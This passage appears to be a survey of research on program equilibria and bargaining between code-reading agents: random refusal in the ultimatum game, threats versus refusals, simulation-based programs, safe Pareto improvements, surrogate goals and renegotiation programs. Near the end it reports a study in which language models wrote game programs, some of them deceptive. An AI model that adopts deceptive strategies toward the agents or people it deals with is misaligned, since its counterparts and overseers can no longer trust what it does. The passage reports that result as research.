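The same difficulty arises in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. If the responder rejects every offer below an equal split, a slight disagreement about what is fair leaves both with nothing.

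Random refusals, such as turning down $40 out of $100 slightly more than one time in six, avoid both problems. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gave a general rule for them. If 50 out of 100 is fair and the proposer keeps x, where x is more than 50, the responder accepts with probability just under 50/x. The proposer then expects just under 50, and the responder just under (100 − x) × 50/x:

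| Proposer keeps | Upper limit on the chance of acceptance | Responder expects just under |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 |

Random refusal applies Yudkowsky's 2013 rule to a game with no intermediate deals. Under that rule, a player accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. If player 1 insists on (3, 2) in the bargaining game and player 2 considers (2.5, 2.5) fair, random refusal gives them at most about (2.5, 1.67). Agents that can also choose intermediate outcomes, through lotteries over the two deals and no deal, could reach (2.5, 2), which is better for player 2 and no worse for player 1.

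Human responders are harsher. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, with $10 to divide, they accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, so proposers averaged $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 respectively. He acknowledges that nobody had derived the policy from a formal theory of rational choice.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the policy to threats in general. You work out a fair outcome, then refuse threats just often enough that the other player would have done better to accept it. In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a coin flip to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. If the other driver commits to going straight, you swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then expects 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is less than 2. For the coin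 flip to be worth 2, swerving while the other goes straight must be worth −1, so you expect about −4. That is worse than always swerving, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters such commitments often enough.

### The line between a threat and a refusal

A responder who rejects 40 out of 100 gives up 40 to influence what proposers offer, and Player 1 would likewise give up 0.2 by doing harm in order to influence the other side. If one is an illegitimate threat and the other is a justified refusal, there must be a criterion that distinguishes them.

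A reader of Samin's post suggested that announcing something you would do anyway isn't a threat. For example, a bank that warns a borrower about missed mortgage payments would repossess the house anyway to get its money back. Samin agreed, except in the case of agents who have deliberately changed what they want to make their warnings credible. This test correctly classifies the bank's warning and player 1's harm, but it also makes the responder's refusal a threat, since the responder would take the 40 if doing so had no effect on anyone's offers.

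Another possible test compares the outcome with what the players would have had if they had never met. A refusal leaves the proposer with 0, where it started, whereas the harm leaves player 2 with −1. The test works for the ultimatum game and the baker. It's less useful in Chicken, because both drivers are already on the road and it isn't clear whether "never met" means an empty road or a swerve.

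Yudkowsky, quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, explains that random refusal is meant to ensure that neither side gains by distorting its idea of what is fair, and "isn't about retaliation". The penalty is just large enough to remove the profit from an unfair offer, and a proposer can avoid it by making a fair one. But the penalty depends on what the responder considers fair. Under the same formula, a responder who considers 90 its fair share would accept an equal split less than 20% of the time. A proposer who considers 50 fair would see that as extortion, and should not raise its offer enough to make the demand profitable. Distinguishing a threat from a refusal under this policy therefore requires some prior standard of fairness.

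### What the proposer has to know

Refusing affects an offer only if the proposer anticipates it. If the proposer would have offered 40 regardless, random refusal lowers the responder's average payoff by almost 7 without improving the offer. Suppose that a fraction r of proposers can read the responder's code and choose the best offer for themselves, while the rest always offer 40. A responder who accepts everything gets almost nothing from the first group and 40 from the second. One who refuses at random gets 50 from the first group and about 33.3 from the second. Random refusal is better if 50r + 33.3(1 − r) is greater than 40(1 − r), which is true when r is above about 12%.

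The proposer should be able to verify the probabilities but not the result of the random draw, so the draw has to come after the offer. If a program contained its random numbers in advance, a proposer could read them and make unfair offers only when the responder was going to accept.

The offer must also be final. If the proposer can try again after a refusal, it can first offer to keep 90, which the responder accepts up to 55.6% of the time, and then propose an equal split if refused. The proposer would average about 72 and the responder about 28. Samin suggests that the responder reject every early offer and randomise only on the last one. A reader pointed out that a proposer may have a good reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and that the responder often can't tell such a change from a tactic.

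### When the proposer commits first

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who says it locked in an offer of 20% before hearing about the responder's policy. The responder can take 20 out of 100, or follow its policy and expect 12.5. Samin advises following the policy regardless of what led to the offer. If responders made an exception for proposers who could no longer change their offers, proposers would lock in their offers beforehand.

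Yudkowsky makes an exception for natural obstacles, since nobody should reject a harvest for being unfairly small. If a robot rejected every offer below $9 out of $10 and he believed someone had designed it, he would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. Fallenstein drew the same distinction between designed and natural obstacles in 2010 for programs that always demand $9. It has the same weakness here, because a designer has an incentive to make the robot look like a natural obstacle.

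The main objection in DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) is that the other side may not adapt. A responder commits to its policy regardless of the proposer's demand to make the proposer adjust, but a proposer can commit regardless of the responder's policy for the same reason. Even agents that choose their policies wisely in advance are then back in a game of Chicken, where each stands firm to the extent that it expects the other to give in, and their expectations may differ.

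The danger is greatest if proposers believe that some responders accept everything. A proposer who keeps 60 and thinks a tenth of responders always accept expects about 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 51, more than the 50 it would get from a fair offer. The other responders can restore the incentive to make fair offers by accepting unfair ones like this no more than about 81% of the time, provided that proposers know this when they commit. But if a proposer believes that more than five sixths of responders accept everything, it expects more than 50 even if all the others always refuse.

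## Guarantees for agents with no common rule of fairness, 2019–2026

Two agents may never agree on a standard of fairness, and neither can count on the other to adapt to its policy. They can still ask the more modest question of how much each can guarantee itself, whatever the other considers fair. Most of the work on this question replaces proof search with programs that either run each other or check that the other's code follows a known template.

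### Simulating the other program

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result never finishes when it meets a copy of itself. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding randomness. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but it has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating instead. The programs above it copy that move in turn, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, a chain contains 99 simulations on average.

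The usual payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. If player 1 submits Oesterheld's program and player 2 submits one that cooperates with it with probability q, player 1's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and player 2 averages 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q. For any ε below 2/3, player 2's average is highest when q = 1, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects averages 1.03 and leaves player 1 with 0.99. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move, also does slightly worse than an opponent that always defects. Oesterheld also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round.

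*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network, but another program can still simulate it. Simulation also doesn't require the programmers to choose compatible theories.

Oesterheld discussed the running time, which grows in proportion to 1/ε, with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview from February 2026. This growth seemed wasteful to Filan because most of the simulations only repeat each other. Oesterheld largely agreed, but thought a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations.

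The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, and Oesterheld was not sure that this is a fault. A strategic opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that exploits the first therefore loses the cooperation of the second if they meet. Filan replied that people who enter real tournaments often just write bad programs, which a good program should exploit. The right choice seems to depend on who is likely to have written the opponent.

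Simulators and provers can cooperate with each other. Suppose player 2's program cooperates if it can prove that, when it cooperates, player 1's program does too. Player 1's simulator either cooperates outright or copies player 2's program, so the proof exists and both players cooperate.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others. The number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, with one number removed at each level. A program stops if the first number on its list is below ε, so all the simulations stop at the same depth. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves a folk theorem for such programs when the players share a source of randomness. Without a shared source, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium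 that Tennenholtz's code-matching programs can.

Simulation doesn't choose a division either, because each program needs a deal to name when it ends the chain of simulations. In the bargaining game with deals worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), suppose that each program would name its own player's favourite. If the programs draw their random numbers separately, each names the two deals about equally often, so they match about half the time and each player averages about 1.25. If they share a list of random numbers, they never match, because both chains stop at the same depth, one at player 1's program and the other at player 2's.

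### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage when players fail to agree. In their model, players send delegates to play a game and cannot assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. Their proposal, a safe Pareto improvement, is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

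In a program game, a safe Pareto improvement is a function f that replaces each player's program with another. For every pair of programs p, each player must get at least as much from f(p) as from p, and for some pair at least one player must get more.

A second kind of improvement deals with threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes agents that give their successors a surrogate goal, something to care about that the original agent did not value. The successor gives in to threats against this goal as readily as it would to threats against the original one. If threats against the surrogate goal are slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will prefer them. The threatener can then demand at most a tiny amount more than before, and carrying out the threat destroys nothing that the original agent cared about.

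None of this requires the players to agree on what is fair. But in the bargaining game both (2, 2) and (2.5, 2.5) improve on no deal, and players who insist on different improvements again fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. Each player also needs a reason to take part, since it might fear that accepting a less bad outcome for failed bargaining will weaken its position.

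### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé tackle both problems for players who maximise their expected payoffs based on possibly wrong beliefs about each other's programs. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, which is a much weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

Players who read each other's code can still fail to agree under this condition. Suppose each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that demands its player's favourite deal but concedes to any program that never concedes. Each player's best reply is then a program that never concedes, so both submit one and both get 0.

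A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that assigns to each outcome one that is at least as good for both players. It does the following:

1. Check whether the opponent's code is also a renegotiation program. If not, run the default against it.
2. If so, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply the rule to that outcome. If the opponent's rule gives the same result, play the matching part. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

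In the bargaining game, the defaults might demand (3, 2) and (2, 3), which results in (0, 0). If both rules replace (0, 0) with (2, 2), each player gets 2 instead. If the defaults already agree on a deal on the frontier, the rules change nothing.

You lose nothing by wrapping your default program in one that can renegotiate, provided that nobody punishes you for doing so. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume each player is certain that nobody will. Formally, a program that does not end up renegotiating with yours must treat yours exactly as it would have treated your default. Renegotiation then either changes nothing or produces an outcome at least as good for you. This shows only that you never do worse by renegotiating, so they also assume that players renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

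Renegotiation programs need to recognise each other's structure, but they don't use proofs. In this respect they are more like the code-matching programs of the 1980s than like FairBot, although the players' defaults can be completely different.

### The Pareto meet minimum

To deal with the selection problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the defaults' result. If the two sets overlap, a selection function that both programs share picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Otherwise, the programs use their defaults.

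Each announcement can depend on how the other program chooses its set. Suppose the overlap would otherwise lead to (2.4, 1.8). If player 1 always includes (2, 2) in its set and player 2 also accepts it, the selection function may pick (2, 2), and player 1 gets 0.4 less. Player 1 would rather offer (2, 2) only to opponents with whom it would otherwise get less than 2.

The guarantee takes its name, the Pareto meet minimum, from earlier work by the economist Matthew Rabin. It gives each player their lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. In the bargaining game, that payoff is 2 for each player, so the guarantee is (2, 2). Each player would also get 2 by conceding everything to the other.

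Suppose the players would otherwise end up at some outcome a. Player 1 adds to its set all the outcomes that

- give player 2 exactly what it gets at a, or its guaranteed minimum if that is higher, and
- give player 1 at least what it gets at a, and at least its guaranteed minimum.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call these outcomes player 1's projection of a. If a is (0, 0), player 1's projection is the line from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and player 2's is the line from (2, 2) to (2, 3).

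As long as player 2's set doesn't shrink in response, player 1 can't lose by adding its projection. There are three cases:

- Player 2 accepts none of the added outcomes, so nothing changes.
- The players would otherwise have had no deal, and now they get one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for both.
- The players would otherwise have had a deal, and every added outcome is at least as good for both as that deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues require the selection function to be transitive, which means that adding such outcomes never leaves anyone worse off.

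The same argument applies to player 2. If both players add their projections, their sets overlap at (2, 2), where the two lines meet, so each gets at least 2 without needing to know which improvement the other prefers.

The argument relies on the belief that player 2 won't respond with a less favourable set. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this belief by arguing that player 2 would have had anything the projection gives it above its minimum anyway, so it seems to gain nothing by retaliating. If player 1 also offered (2.5, 2.5), an opponent that would have settled for (3, 2) could drop (3, 2) from its set and gain half a unit at player 1's expense.

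The players need the same selection function, but choosing one need not cause a new conflict. If a function tends to favour player 2, player 1 can announce a narrower set and reach the result it would have reached under a different function. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing the function to agreeing on a programming language. The generous agents of 2015 could not compensate this way, because their acceptable sets were fixed and each gained from a different ordering.

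### Why the guarantee stops at (2, 2)

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that letting the programs renegotiate repeatedly, with some progress required in every round, does not in general raise the minimum they are guaranteed. For any margin above that minimum, however small, there are beliefs that meet all of the paper's assumptions and still leave every player within that margin of the minimum.

Suppose the bargaining game has ten rounds. Player 1 believes that player 2 will gradually let it have more, probably reaching 2.99 by the last round, with a small chance of the full 3. Player 1 can secure 2.99 by raising its offer to player 2 by a thousandth of a unit each round, from 2 to 2.01. If it concedes less than that in total, it risks missing the last round's improvement and ending up with about 2.89. So it offers 2.01 and no more. If player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1, each allows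 the other only 2.01, and they finish at (2.01, 2.01) after improving in all ten rounds.

### Comparison with the 2013 rule

Without a slope, Yudkowsky's rule also leads to (2, 2) if the players consider (3, 2) and (2, 3) fair. Each player gets their payoff from the other player's favourite point on the frontier, and the payoffs in the Pareto meet minimum come from the same points.

The two approaches give different results when the players are less extreme. If player 1 moves its fairness point to (2.5, 2.5), the 2013 rule gives (2, 2.5), but the guarantee remains (2, 2). The guarantee is a floor that depends only on the frontier, and the players may do better by announcing larger sets. But a slope of 0.1 lowers the result of the original claims to about 1.89 each, which is below the floor. Random refusal can also take a player below it.

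The guarantee may be worth very little. When two players divide a dollar, each player's worst outcome on the frontier is nothing, so the guarantee is (0, 0). If each considers 60 cents its fair share and would leave the other 40, the 2013 rule gives them 40 cents each, while the guarantee only ensures that neither ends up with less than nothing. That matters if the alternative is a war that would leave both sides worse off than surrendering, but not if the alternative is no deal.

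With more than two players, there may be no outcome that gives everyone exactly the minimum. In the earlier game with deals worth (4, 1, 3), (1, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 4), the lowest frontier payoffs are 1, 1 and 3. Every deal gives each player at least that much, but no lottery gives exactly (1, 1, 3). If the players would otherwise have no deal, player 3's projection is empty, because player 3 can't get 3 or more while the other two get only 1 each. The theorem excludes such games because it assumes that no player's projection is empty.

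The later work adds to the 2013 rule the argument that each player does no worse by taking part, whatever program it would otherwise have chosen.

### What remains unproved

In an April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk set out the gaps. The most direct problem is that the program behind the guarantee offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that such an opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder.

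The guarantee makes failure less harmful and so may make it more common. Suppose player 1 would certainly accept (2.5, 2.5) and might accept (2, 3), and player 2 must decide which to insist on. If player 2 gets 0 on failure, holding out for 3 is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than five times in six. If the guarantee makes the failure outcome (2, 2), holding out is worthwhile whenever it succeeds more than half the time.

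The proposed repair is for player 1 to offer the fallback only if player 2 doesn't bargain harder because of it. If player 2 raised its demands, it would then lose the fallback that made raising them attractive. The agenda describes this repair as apparently straightforward but not yet confirmed.

Even a conditional offer may not be enough, since an agent could raise its demands before the programs ever meet. The agenda separates two standards that a counterpart might insist on:

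- Participation independence: the agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the first standard but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% of the gains whether or not its counterpart takes part, but have chosen that figure only because it expected a soft landing. If it had known there would be none, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers disagree about whether the second standard is necessary.

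The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also fail. It is plausible if agents set their demands using detailed information about each other. But an agent that fears exploitation may deliberately use cruder information, such as whether its counterpart takes part in these improvements. It could then bargain harder against everyone who does.

The results also assume that the players commit simultaneously and independently. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the agenda calls for a more precise check. Finally, each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it never faced. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since a counterpart would only have to verify that the agent's goal had changed. But they may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining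 commitment.

### Bargaining without an equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops several of these assumptions. The model divides the interaction at a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program each has committed to. After T, the programs bargain by reporting their demands and what each agent will do if talks fail. They then either split the resource or carry out those plans.

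At any moment before T, each agent can do three things. It can commit to a restriction on its eventual program, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to make commitments credible. Commitments can be partial. For example, an agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal and leave the choice of program for later.

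A program in this model may still use proofs. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. But the model doesn't require agents to be able to read source code, commit at the same time or maximise expected utility. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact.

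The model also doesn't imply that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why by going through the ways an agent might try to make its demands compatible with the other's.

Player 2 could look at player 1's program before choosing its own. But player 1 can anticipate this and add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked, since a player who looks first is probably willing to adapt. In the bargaining game, looking might secure player 2 a payoff of 2. Committing to (2, 3) without looking is better on average if player 2 thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of success. If both players reason this way, both may commit without looking and get 0.

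Player 2 could instead commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Player 1 can exploit this by adding a clause that demands more from such programs. A renegotiation program with suitable conditions prevents this by refusing to renegotiate with any opponent that demands more from it than from the program's default.

The last possibility is that the two agents reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Sharing a decision theory is not enough, because the agents may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or approximate the theory in different ways.

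DiGiovanni also considers whether rational agents would learn to predict each other, as some formal results suggest. He doubts that they could do so from past behaviour, because agents revise their views of each other over time and most earlier encounters would have had lower stakes. He accepts that uncertainty alone doesn't prove that agents will fail to reach an equilibrium. He proposes asking which beliefs such agents might plausibly hold and working out the consequences. So far this approach explains how bargaining can fail but doesn't predict how much each agent gets.

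### Agents that learn

All of these programs know a great deal about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates 80% of the time, but player 2's cooperation also falls, to 90%, and player 1's average payoff drops to 2.9.

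With a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, including very unequal ones. More natural measures narrow the range. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, under certain conditions on the measure, there is only one efficient equilibrium and it gives both players the same payoff. The theorem covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above. It does not cover the bargaining game, because naming a deal there is worth nothing unless the other player names it too.

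Neural networks that started from random settings and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents found partly cooperative equilibria.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) also starts from learning. It argues that cooperation should follow from how a general reasoner handles any problem, and criticises the results about modal agents for relying on agents designed for specific games. An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that only partly describe its environment, and judges each policy by the worst case that a hypothesis allows. In a repeated game, the agent starts with hypotheses that imply it can get a high payoff, and turns to less optimistic ones as the other player's behaviour refutes them. Two such agents typically reach an efficient outcome, though not always, and the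 argument is still an informal sketch of a simplified case. In the bargaining game, the division would presumably depend on which agent lowered its expectations faster.

Language models can already read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other programs. They also had models submit programs in repeated games, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised their own payoffs and some were deceptive.

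The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests that bear more directly on bargaining. Its researchers will look for cases where a model recommends a commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements, or fails to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help. As of April 2026, they had found models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given substantial background material, but useful for some of the conceptual work.
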